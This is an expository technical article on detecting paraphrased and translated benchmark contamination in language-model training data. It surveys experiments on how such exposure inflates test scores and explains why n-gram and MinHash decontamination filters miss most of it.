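# Detecting translated and paraphrased training data in claims about AI capability

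## What counts as reuse of training data

A large language model is a program that learns to write text and code from a very large body of existing text and code, called its training corpus. Much of what people ask of such models has been done before, so a model may produce a good answer either by working it out or by reproducing something from the corpus, perhaps in other words or in another language. The answer often looks the same either way, so researchers have built a range of checks to tell which happened.

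These checks matter most for capability claims, which are public statements that an AI system can do something, based on a score or a finished piece of work. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen copies of the company's model, Claude, had written a C compiler "from scratch" and without internet access. But the source code of several C compilers has long been public, and models learn from published code, so the finished compiler alone doesn't show how much the copies worked out and how much Claude had already learned in training.

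A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as programming exercises, with a rule for marking the answers. Contamination is the presence of those items, their answers or close equivalents in the training corpus. It is common. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 put the contaminated share of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, at 25%.

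Researchers disagree about how close an equivalent has to be to count as reuse. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, found no unified definition in the field. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, propose a broad one that covers any leakage of information that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one test item. They describe the leaked part of the corpus as f(D), where D is the test set and f can chain several operations. These include selecting some of the items, scattering them among unrelated documents, deleting the question, rewording the text and adding material around it. If every item is reworded and the results are scattered, a search for the original wording may find nothing, although every answer is in the corpus. Under this definition, even a second,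 independent summary of a book contaminates a test that asks for a summary of that book.

### From copying to knowing

Reuse of training data ranges from exact duplicates to ordinary learned knowledge. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words, another human language or another programming language. Reuse of a design is more distant, because the code is new but the algorithm or architecture comes from an existing source. Ordinary learned knowledge is the most distant kind, and includes what a loop does in Python or what people expect when they ask for a summary. Palavalli and colleagues do not count this last kind, or practice on other datasets for the same task, as contamination.

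Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give an idea of how often the middle degrees occur. They searched training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training corpus is public, for semantic duplicates of two programming benchmarks, CodeForces (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners). A language model then sorted 2,350 confirmed pairs by type of duplication.

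| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly verbatim restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |

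Translation of either kind makes up about 2% of the CodeForces pairs and 9% of the MBPP pairs. CodeForces items are mostly prose, which probably explains why so few of their duplicates cross between programming languages. The shares also depend on the search, which drew its candidates from the training items whose embeddings were closest to each test item's (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with texts of similar meaning close together). The table therefore underrepresents any form of reuse that the embedding fails to place close to the test item. Each pair could also go into only one row, even if it was, say, both a translation and a generalization.

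Two of the published MBPP pairs show how loose "the same content" can be. In the first, the test item is to write a Python function that returns the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a C function for the same task. The C function contains the expression `(4/3)`, which C evaluates as 1 because it uses whole-number division, so for a sphere of radius 1 it returns 3.14, while the Python function returns 4.19. In the second, the test item is to sort a dictionary by value, and its duplicate is a Python snippet under a Chinese comment with the same request. The snippet sorts in ascending order, while the benchmark's solution sorts in descending order. The pipeline labels both pairs "equivalent". The language model that judged MBPP pairs was instructed to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, and the tasks do match, but a check that ran the code would reject both pairs.

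### Four small functions

A smaller example helps show what a check should do. Function A sums the squares of the even numbers in a list.

```python
# A
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            result += n ** 2
    return result
```

B is A with other names.

```python
# B
def accumulate(values):
    acc = 0
    for v in values:
        if v % 2 == 0:
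            acc += v ** 2
    return acc
```

C does the same job in Rust, with a chain of iterator operations in place of the loop.

```rust
// C
fn total(numbers: &[i64]) -> i64 {
    numbers.iter()
        .filter(|n| *n % 2 == 0)
        .map(|n| n * n)
        .sum()
}
```

D is again a Python loop that adds up the cubes of the odd numbers. Apart from its label, it differs from A in two characters.

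```python
# D
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 1:
            result += n ** 3
    return result
```

Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, functions A, B and C return 20, and D returns 28. A good check should therefore match A, B and C with one another but not with D. Text similarity gives nearly the opposite ranking, because of the other three functions, D is the closest to A and C is the furthest.

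There are two complications. C stores its numbers in 64 bits while Python's integers grow as needed, so A and C agree only until a value passes about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Almost nobody would deny that C translates A on that account, but a strict test of equal behaviour needs a rule for such cases. The other complication is design. All four functions filter a list, transform what is left and add it up, so anyone who counts a shared design as reuse could match D as well. At that level of abstraction, though, a large part of any introductory programming course matches too, and a match stops carrying information. (If D had squared the odd numbers instead of cubing them, it would have come close to what Spiesberger and colleagues call a logical complement, which they do count.)

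### Which degrees cost credit

Hardly anyone defends a score that rests on exact duplicates of test items, but people disagree about paraphrases and translations. Yang and colleagues treat both, including a Python solution rewritten in C or Java, as contamination that developers should remove, because training on them can greatly raise a score.

Spiesberger and colleagues go further, counting a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second, which can be solved with a standard textbook method called Kadane's algorithm. It is not obvious that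 this kind of reuse should count against a model, since most of the difficulty is in seeing the substitution, and an interviewer would give a human candidate credit for it. The definition does exclude training problems that solve only part of the test problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether test questions that leak into training data without their answers count as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues generally do not count them, though they concede that such leaks probably help the model. Other researchers count them when the test is a classification task.

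Programmers who judge finished software tend to compare what models do with what human programmers do. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) concluded from reading the code that Claude had in effect translated large parts of two existing compilers, LLVM and GCC, into Rust. Lattner finds nothing novel in the result, but calls it ridiculous to criticize the project for learning from earlier work, since Lattner learned from GCC in the same way when creating LLVM. The programmer antirez doubts that models normally work by reproducing stored copies. He thinks they mostly assemble known techniques into new code, and notes that human programmers also read existing implementations and borrow from them. Both programmers base their judgements on experience, not on a measured comparison.

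The comparison with people who reuse existing work is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it is less help in deciding what the result demonstrates. Someone who rewrites an existing compiler in a new language has shown that they can translate a compiler, which is hard and useful, but not that they could have designed one.

Spiesberger and colleagues also raise an objection to their own project. They call generalization shallow when a gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Shallow generalization may be enough, they note, because a model can be useful without generalizing far if developers include every common task in the training data. They accept this point but ask people who rely on it to say so, since people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are strictly separate. They add that even perfect interpolation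 between known examples may not amount to the ability to handle new kinds of problems.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is precise. Whether a program compiles Linux doesn't depend on where its code came from, and the claim that a model can translate a known design into another language already assumes a source. Closer reuse does weaken the claim that a model wrote a program "from scratch", or that its score is evidence of reasoning on new problems.

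### What the evaluator can see

The possible checks depend on how much access an evaluator has to the training data. Those with the most access can search the whole corpus, as anyone can with Olmo 3 and a company can with its own models. Even then, the search is rarely complete. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of the far larger pretraining data, so a source they did not find may still be in the rest.

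In the second position, the model is open but the corpus is closed, as with the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) and look for passages that it predicts suspiciously well. In the third position, the evaluator sees only outputs. Outsiders are usually in this position with the strongest commercial models, because their interfaces expose little or no probability information (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Tells*).

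The labels used in the literature only partly match these positions. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to token probabilities and "black-box" for access to outputs alone, which fits. But Cheng and colleagues' "white-box" category covers both access to the corpus and access to the model's internals, and many evaluators can access the internals but not the corpus. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) divides methods by whether the training data is open, which is the more useful distinction here.

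Suppose the corpus contains C, and the model, when asked, writes A. An evaluator with access to the corpus can find C if the search covers other programming languages. An evaluator with access only to the model can measure how well it predicts the text of A, but the model never saw that text. Yang and colleagues point out the same weakness in a related check, which gives a model half of a test item and asks it to complete the rest. They note that a model trained on a variation will not complete the original. An evaluator who sees only outputs has little evidence beyond a correct Python function.

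### Three questions

People arguing about reuse often treat three questions as one: whether the source was in the training corpus, whether the model used it, and whether the model would have succeeded without it.

Training data can contain test items without raising the model's score on them. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Magar and Schwartz, who found that models do not always exploit what they have memorized. Whether they do depends on the model's size, the learning rate and when in training the leaked items appear. Some researchers call overlap contamination only if it raises performance. That effect is reasonable to measure, but this definition makes the word useless for describing what the corpus contains.

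The third question is how a model trained without a given example would behave, and that model usually does not exist. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to pose this question. A training example z consists of an opening p and a continuation x. A target model is trained on a dataset 𝒟 that includes z, a reference model is trained on 𝒟 without z, and both are given p. If the target produces x and the reference does not, the target has memorized x in the counterfactual sense. If both produce x, the match is no evidence that z made the difference.

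That second outcome is not rare. In one of their comparisons, the target model reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in a dataset almost verbatim, and a reference model that had not yet trained on that dataset reproduced 1.2%. The reference model may have seen near-identical code elsewhere, or the functions may be so conventional that the opening lines nearly determine the rest. Function A is that conventional, so a large corpus of code very likely contains it, and a competent model could very likely write it without having seen that copy.

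The third question also doesn't specify what "without it" excludes. If the corpus contains A, B and C, and the reference model trains on everything except A, it can still learn the function from B or C. Both models then succeed, and the test indicates that the target doesn't depend on A, though it may depend heavily on the group. To find out whether a model could have succeeded without a source, the evaluator has to find and remove its paraphrases and translations too.

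## How translated and paraphrased exposure changes test scores

When no reference model exists, researchers can make one. They take an open model, train one copy on altered versions of the test items, and compare its score with the score of a copy not trained on them. Most of these experiments use finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a small dataset.

### Whole test sets in other words

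In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the items of three benchmarks and kept only the rewordings that a search for shared wording failed to flag. They then finetuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and its programming variant CodeLlama on these rewordings. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Those scores matched those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

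Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU items also raised the same model's score, to 80.9%. When the researchers altered only the questions and left the answer options unchanged, it reached 93.7%, so part of the gain probably came from recognizing the options. On HumanEval, which requires solutions in Python, training on solutions in C raised the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 36.0% to 48.2%. Training on solutions in C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java together raised it to 67.1%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4.

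In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, on test sets translated into seven languages, then tested them in English. Each run used one translated test set for 36 epochs (passes through the data). On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions, LLaMA3-8B's score rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the language. Its gains on MMLU ranged from 1 point after training in German to 17 points after Spanish. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, half of the fourteen runs lowered the score, which the researchers attribute to poor translations. They suspect that arithmetic and facts are easier to memorize than reasoning in words. The MathQA result may have a simpler explanation, since most of the answer options are numbers, which look the same in every language.

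These experiments are closer to an upper limit on the effect of exposure than to an estimate of what happens by accident, because the models trained on the altered test sets many times. The experiments also held back no test items, so the scores can't show whether a model memorized particular questions or got better at questions of that kind.

### Arabic exposure and English scores

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) finetuned four small open models on a fixed set of English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the test items, then tested them on the English originals. The 0% models were therefore still finetuned on the English training questions. MMLU requires the model to know the answer, while the second benchmark, XQuAD, supplies a passage that contains it and scores how far the model's words overlap with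 the reference answer.

| Benchmark | Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.690 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.553 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.581 |
| MMLU | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.332 | 0.381 | 0.389 | 0.431 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 1B | 0.220 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.284 |
| XQuAD | Mistral 7B | 0.302 | 0.455 | 0.272 | 0.114 |
| XQuAD | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.510 | 0.564 |
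| XQuAD | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.364 | 0.459 | 0.558 | 0.569 |
| XQuAD | Gemma 3 1B | 0.364 | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.606 |

All four models improved on MMLU at every step, by 11.3 points in total for Mistral and 2.8 for Qwen, yet a check based on token probabilities did not detect the exposure. On XQuAD, LLaMA and Gemma improved throughout and Qwen improved after a dip, but Mistral jumped at 10% and then fell to little more than a third of its clean score. Abbas and colleagues do not claim a general effect on XQuAD, reasoning that exposure has a less direct influence when the test itself supplies the passage.

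The design can't separate recalling test items from learning the test format, as the paper acknowledges. Adding more Arabic items also meant more training, and the study held out no test items, so a model could have improved just by practicing four-option questions. Gemma starts at 22%, below the 25% that guessing would give, so part of its gain may come only from learning to answer in the expected way.

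LLaMA gained 4.9 points when a tenth of the test items were in its training data. It already answered a third of the test correctly, so recall of the exposed items could have added at most 6.7 points. For recall alone to explain the gain, LLaMA would have had to fix about three quarters of its mistakes on those items, yet it fixed only 15% of its mistakes when every item was exposed. Mistral, by contrast, gained 9 of its 11 points between 50% and 100% exposure, and neither explanation fits that pattern neatly.

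### Recall of particular items

Holding out some of the test items solves much of this problem. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) finetuned models on the original wording of 100 out of 200 GSM8K questions. They then subtracted the score change on the other 100 from the score change on the leaked 100. Improvements in arithmetic or in following the answer format should raise both scores about equally and cancel out, so the difference is mostly the gain from having seen the leaked questions.

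Opoku and Banahene averaged the results over four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained four times. The models gained 25 points on leaked questions in the wording used for training and 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen. Opoku and Banahene estimated that 76% of the effect carried over to new wording, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The gains varied widely between models. SmolLM2 gained 12.5 points on the leaked wording and only 4 on paraphrases, with an interval that includes zero. OLMo-2-1B gained 46 and 36, but in one run it lost 34 points on the questions left out of training, so much of its effect comes from a general decline that the leaked questions did not share.

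A similar experiment on one model used ARC-Challenge and a deeper paraphrase that reworded the question and all four options. Across four training runs, scores on the leaked items rose by about 20 points in this form. When the researchers repeated the finetuning without any leaked items, the score changes on the two halves were within 2 points of each other, so the procedure itself probably did not produce the effect.

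Their first attempt on ARC-Challenge had failed, with accuracy on the leaked questions falling by 18 points. The leaked records ended with the letter of the correct option, but the scoring program compared the probabilities of the options' texts and never showed the model any letters. After the researchers replaced the letter with the text of the answer, the leaked questions gained 49 points over the others. So exposure may raise a score only if its form matches the way the test is scored, and a lower score, as in some of the runs by Yao and colleagues, doesn't prove that the model retained nothing.

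*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examines the reverse case, training on paraphrases, in a reanalysis of 74 versions of Llama 2 with known exposure. Models finetuned on paraphrased test items scored 33 points higher on those paraphrases than on newly written items of the same kind. After correction for difficulty, they scored 9 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases. If the two figures are comparable, these models kept an advantage of roughly 24 points on originals that were not in their finetuning data. Two models trained only on the benchmarks' official practice questions showed no such gaps.

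### Shallow generalization

Opoku and Banahene's method subtracts any score gain on the held-out items. Spiesberger and colleagues set out to measure that gain. They finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark (the seen half) and tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples.

The researchers made semantic duplicates differently for each of the three benchmarks. MuSR contains murder mysteries that a language model wrote from a tree of facts, and its duplicates are new stories written from the same tree or from one altered without changing the solution. ZebraLogic contains logic grid puzzles, which the researchers reworded, reordered or moved to new subjects (for example, from colours to shapes). For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they used alternative solutions. As a further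 comparison, they trained on the corpus items whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark but which were not duplicates.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where there were several variants. Without duplicates in the training data there is no seen half, so those rows give one score for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
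| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | No finetuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | No finetuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
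| ZebraLogic | Similar, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | No finetuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The clearest case is MuSR, where Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points whether the duplicates were exact or semantic, and rose as much on mysteries that had no duplicate in training. Recall of items can't explain the equal gain. The model seems to have learned a method for solving this type of mystery, probably from the worked solutions. Those solutions came from Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. With solutions from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, Olmo 3 reached only about 82%.

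Accuracy on the related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call the combination of these two results shallow generalization, but the flat score is the weaker evidence of the two. Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, and a model that can barely do the puzzles might not score higher even if it had improved. The researchers acknowledge that a flat score on such a control is only weak evidence.

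On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised accuracy on both halves of the test set, semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and combining all three alterations lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers tentatively attribute the drop to the combined changes making the puzzles and their worked solutions too different in style from the test. The ZebraLogic results are also seriously flawed because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained exact copies of about half of the test set, so many of the "unseen" puzzles had already appeared in training. The related benchmark here was ARC-Challenge, whose science questions are a poor substitute for logic puzzles.

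The MBPP results don't fit this pattern. Exact duplicates added 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half, which looks like recall. Semantic duplicates added 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. With a standard error of 3.4 points on each score, the 7-point gain could be chance. But scores on HumanEval, a related benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP, so the effect isn't shallow by the researchers' definition.

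An earlier draft, *soft contamination*, suggests that its duplicates may have been varied enough to require some real generalization. This is plausible, because the instructions for writing them asked for a different approach each time and an explanatory comment above every line of code. Such data resembles a short Python course, and it seems wrong to count the resulting improvement in Python against the model. The starting model was also already contaminated, since Olmo 3's corpus contains semantic duplicates of every MBPP test item.

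Training on similar items that were not duplicates raised no score by more than 3 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough to produce the gains. This comparison is less informative for MuSR, because even the closest items in the data they searched did not resemble its mysteries. ZebraLogic is a better test, because most of its close matches were easier puzzles of the same family. Training on the closest non-duplicates cut ZebraLogic accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%.

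### Smaller doses and earlier exposure

A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested duplicates mixed with ordinary data. They estimated from their search of Olmo 3's corpus that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary finetuning examples with four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries. A clean run kept all the ordinary examples, and a third run used exact copies instead of the duplicates. The accuracies after ten epochs, in percent, were as follows.

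| Model | Half | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Models trained on semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean models on mysteries that had no duplicate in the data. Their scores were only 3 to 7 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen half, so most of the benefit again came from practice at the type of puzzle. When trained on exact copies, the two Qwen models answered almost every seen item correctly and scored 25 to 34 points lower on the rest. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable of the three. There was no difference on unseen items after five epochs, and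 part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

This dose is only as realistic as the estimate of 4 in 10,000, which the researchers call conservative. Across the 257 tasks in MBPP's test set, that rate implies that about a tenth of the training data duplicates some task, unless many examples duplicate several tasks. Duplicates of MBPP's simple exercises are easy to find. The same rate is hypothetical for a benchmark of unusual puzzles such as MuSR, for which the search found no natural duplicates.

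Finetuning also comes at the end of training, when a model has little time left to forget. Accidental exposure would often happen earlier, during pretraining. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added machine translation tests to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used exact copies, so their results are better evidence about timing and model size than about rewording. Adding sentences together with their reference translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the smaller model's by about 9. The gains were up to 26 points smaller on the following year's test, which they had kept out of the data. Adding sentences without their translations made little difference, which suggests that leaked questions matter much less without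 their answers.

The gains from early exposure faded with further training. In one case, a gain of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over 100,000 more steps. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore ask whether finetuning experiments exaggerate the effect. However, exposure spread evenly through pretraining left the largest gains, larger than those from concentrated exposure near the end. They consider evenly spread exposure more realistic.

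In one pretraining experiment, memorizing test problems did not help models solve reworded versions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text that contained as many as 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores on the original problems rose steeply at around 100 copies and eventually reached the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model scored 0.04% or less, no better than a model that had seen no copies.

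This conflicts with the 19 points that Opoku and Banahene measured on paraphrases, most likely because the models differ in ability. A model that can't solve any MATH problems has little ability to connect a reworded problem with the solution it memorized, whereas models that already do some arithmetic can make that connection. Similarly, Kocyigit and colleagues found that planted tests had no measurable effect in languages that were nearly absent from the training data. If this explanation is right, stronger models should transfer more of what they memorized from one wording to another. None of these experiments planted test material in a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so applying this to the leading models is an extrapolation.

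Spiesberger and colleagues hold that benchmark gains are confounded, and so partly shallow, but not illusory. They expect some readers to take their results as a debunking of AI progress, and they worry that this misreading would make people complacent about the near-term effects of AI. Their data support the more modest claim. Ten points on one benchmark can reverse a comparison between two similar models, but their experiments don't measure how much of the rise in scores over the years came from duplicates. They also ask readers not to single out Olmo 3, whose contamination is visible only because its developers published the training data.

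## String matching against the training data

Developers normally try to delete test items from a corpus before training on it, a step called decontamination. Most developers look for wording that the corpus shares with the test, because computers can compare strings fast enough to cover trillions of words. They usually compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens.

### How the search works

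*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, gives a typical procedure. Its developers first normalise the text of each benchmark so that trivial differences don't hide a match. They convert characters to a standard form, change capitals to lower case, split the text into tokens and drop common English words. Then they cut each item into overlapping 13-grams (a text of 20 tokens contains eight). They discard 13-grams that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate or that occur in the benchmark's official training questions. A program then checks the corpus against an index of the remaining 13-grams.

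For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers built an index of the 8-grams in 208 benchmarks, storing each as a hash (a short number derived from the text). A program then looked up the 8-grams of each training document, which takes about the same time however many test items the index holds. It recorded the file and line of every match, and the developers removed the matching documents.

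Some rules require more overlap than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing a document only if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams of a test item. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4.

### The four functions under this check

A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

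J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

S and T are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, and J runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets).

The first section introduced four small functions: A, its renamed copy B, its Rust translation C, and D, which looks like A but computes something else. If each name, number, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token, and labels and layout are ignored, A has 28 tokens and 26 different 3-grams.

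| Pair | 3-grams in both | 3-grams in either | Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 5 | 47 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 4 | 64 | 0.06 |
| A and D | 20 | 32 | 0.63 |

D is the only one that should not match A, but it scores about six times as high as B and ten times as high as C. It differs from A in two tokens, each of which changes three 3-grams, whereas the new names in B change 21. Three of the four 3-grams that C shares with A come from the expression `n % 2 == 0`.

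A different n doesn't fix this. Neither B nor C shares more than five tokens in a row with A, so with 6-grams or longer both score zero. With 5-grams each has a single match, but so does a great deal of unrelated code that tests for even numbers. D still shares 7 of A's 16 13-grams, or 44%, so the Beam rule would delete D as a copy of A and keep both B and C. (A model's own tokenizer would cut the code a little differently, which would shift these counts.)

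The 50-character rule depends heavily on normalisation. A and D share a run of 77 characters, so the rule matches them. If the program first removes spaces and line breaks, the run shrinks to 47 characters and the rule no longer matches them.

Computing J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A program hashes every n-gram in a text and keeps only the smallest hash. Across two texts, each distinct n-gram is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two texts' minima match only if the n-gram with the smallest hash occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. With 128 different hash functions, the share of minima that match would typically be within about 0.04 of the true J for A and D. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups texts with similar minima so that the program compares only likely pairs.

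MinHash is a faster way to compute J, so it fails in the same cases. The Beam team uses it to remove repeated documents within the corpus, not to find test items. J is a poor measure for finding test items because it is low whenever a short test item sits inside a long document, even if the copy is perfect. Measuring the share of the test item's n-grams that appear in the document, as the 30% rule does, avoids this problem.

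### Published filters on real duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues reran several published procedures on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's corpus. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs that each procedure would have removed.

| Procedure | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
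| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (J of at least 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined figure for MBPP includes matches from a code clone tool and a code embedding model, which each caught about 0.2%. The researchers did not run either on CodeForces, whose items are mostly prose.

The CodeForces percentages are based on 1,150 pairs. The best single method removed 75 of these pairs, and all the methods together removed 125. The methods evidently catch different pairs, so running several is worthwhile. But the researchers classed 15.3% of the pairs, or about 176, as nearly verbatim restatements. Even if every removed pair was one of these, the methods together missed at least 50 restatements that a human reader would recognise at once.

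MBPP probably fares worse because its items are so short. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words and can't contain a 13-gram, so a match has to include some of the solution code, where a different variable name can break it. Only 2.2% of MBPP's pairs are nearly verbatim, so there are also few near-copies to find. A CodeForces problem is several paragraphs long, and even a rewritten version tends to keep a few long phrases.

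These percentages come from a hard test of string matching. More than 60% of the CodeForces pairs and 40% of the MBPP pairs share only an algorithm, which n-gram filters are not designed to detect. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so the sample may lack the copies that such filters catch most easily.

String matching performs better when reuse is defined more narrowly. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared sixteen open collections of mathematics training problems with six benchmarks. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs without seeing any similarity scores. They counted a pair as genuine if the training item was the same problem, possibly reworded, or gave away the solution.

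On collections set aside for the final test, exact matching after normalisation made no false matches but found only 7% of the genuine pairs. Xin added two looser rules, which flagged a pair if the training item contained at least half of the test item's 13-grams or if MinHash estimated their Jaccard similarity at 0.7 or more. With these rules, the filter found 30% of the genuine pairs, and 70% of the pairs it flagged were genuine. The true share found may be lower, because Xin could count only duplicates that an earlier search had already identified as candidates.

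String matching misses almost all translated text, since two languages share little besides numbers and names. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus machine-translated into 36 languages. To compare models trained with and without suspect documents, its developers filtered the English sources before translating them, while the wording could still match. They did not apply this filter to the released corpus. The approach works only for translations that the developers make themselves, so it can't catch a test item whose Chinese translation was already on the web.

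In the most contaminated part of the *K2-Horizon* data, 0.026% of documents matched a benchmark, and the developers call contamination rare throughout. They also say that their search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items, so this low figure measures only shared wording.

### Matches without reuse

String matching also produces false alarms. Yang and colleagues give an example of two MMLU questions about group theory that ask about different theorems but offer the same four answers, "True, True", "False, False" and so on. An n-gram search matches the questions on the answers alone. Yang and colleagues found that long numbers and technical names also cause accidental matches.

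Competition problems also contain stock phrases that can produce false matches. Spiesberger and colleagues print two unrelated CodeForces problems that both contain the phrase "It is guaranteed that the sum of n over all test cases does not ...". The phrase is 15 words long, so the two problems share three 13-grams. Some of the CodeForces pairs that the filters removed may therefore have matched only on stock phrases.

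False alarms were common in Xin's data too. In the part of the sample meant for setting thresholds, only 18% of the pairs that the looser rules flagged were genuine, compared with 70% in the final test under the same rules. Xin counted problems with the same template but different numbers, such as A and D, as false matches, and collections of mathematics problems contain many such pairs. The looser rules removed only 1,021 of about 1.67 million training items, so little data was wasted. A false alarm matters more when someone cites the match as evidence that a model copied.

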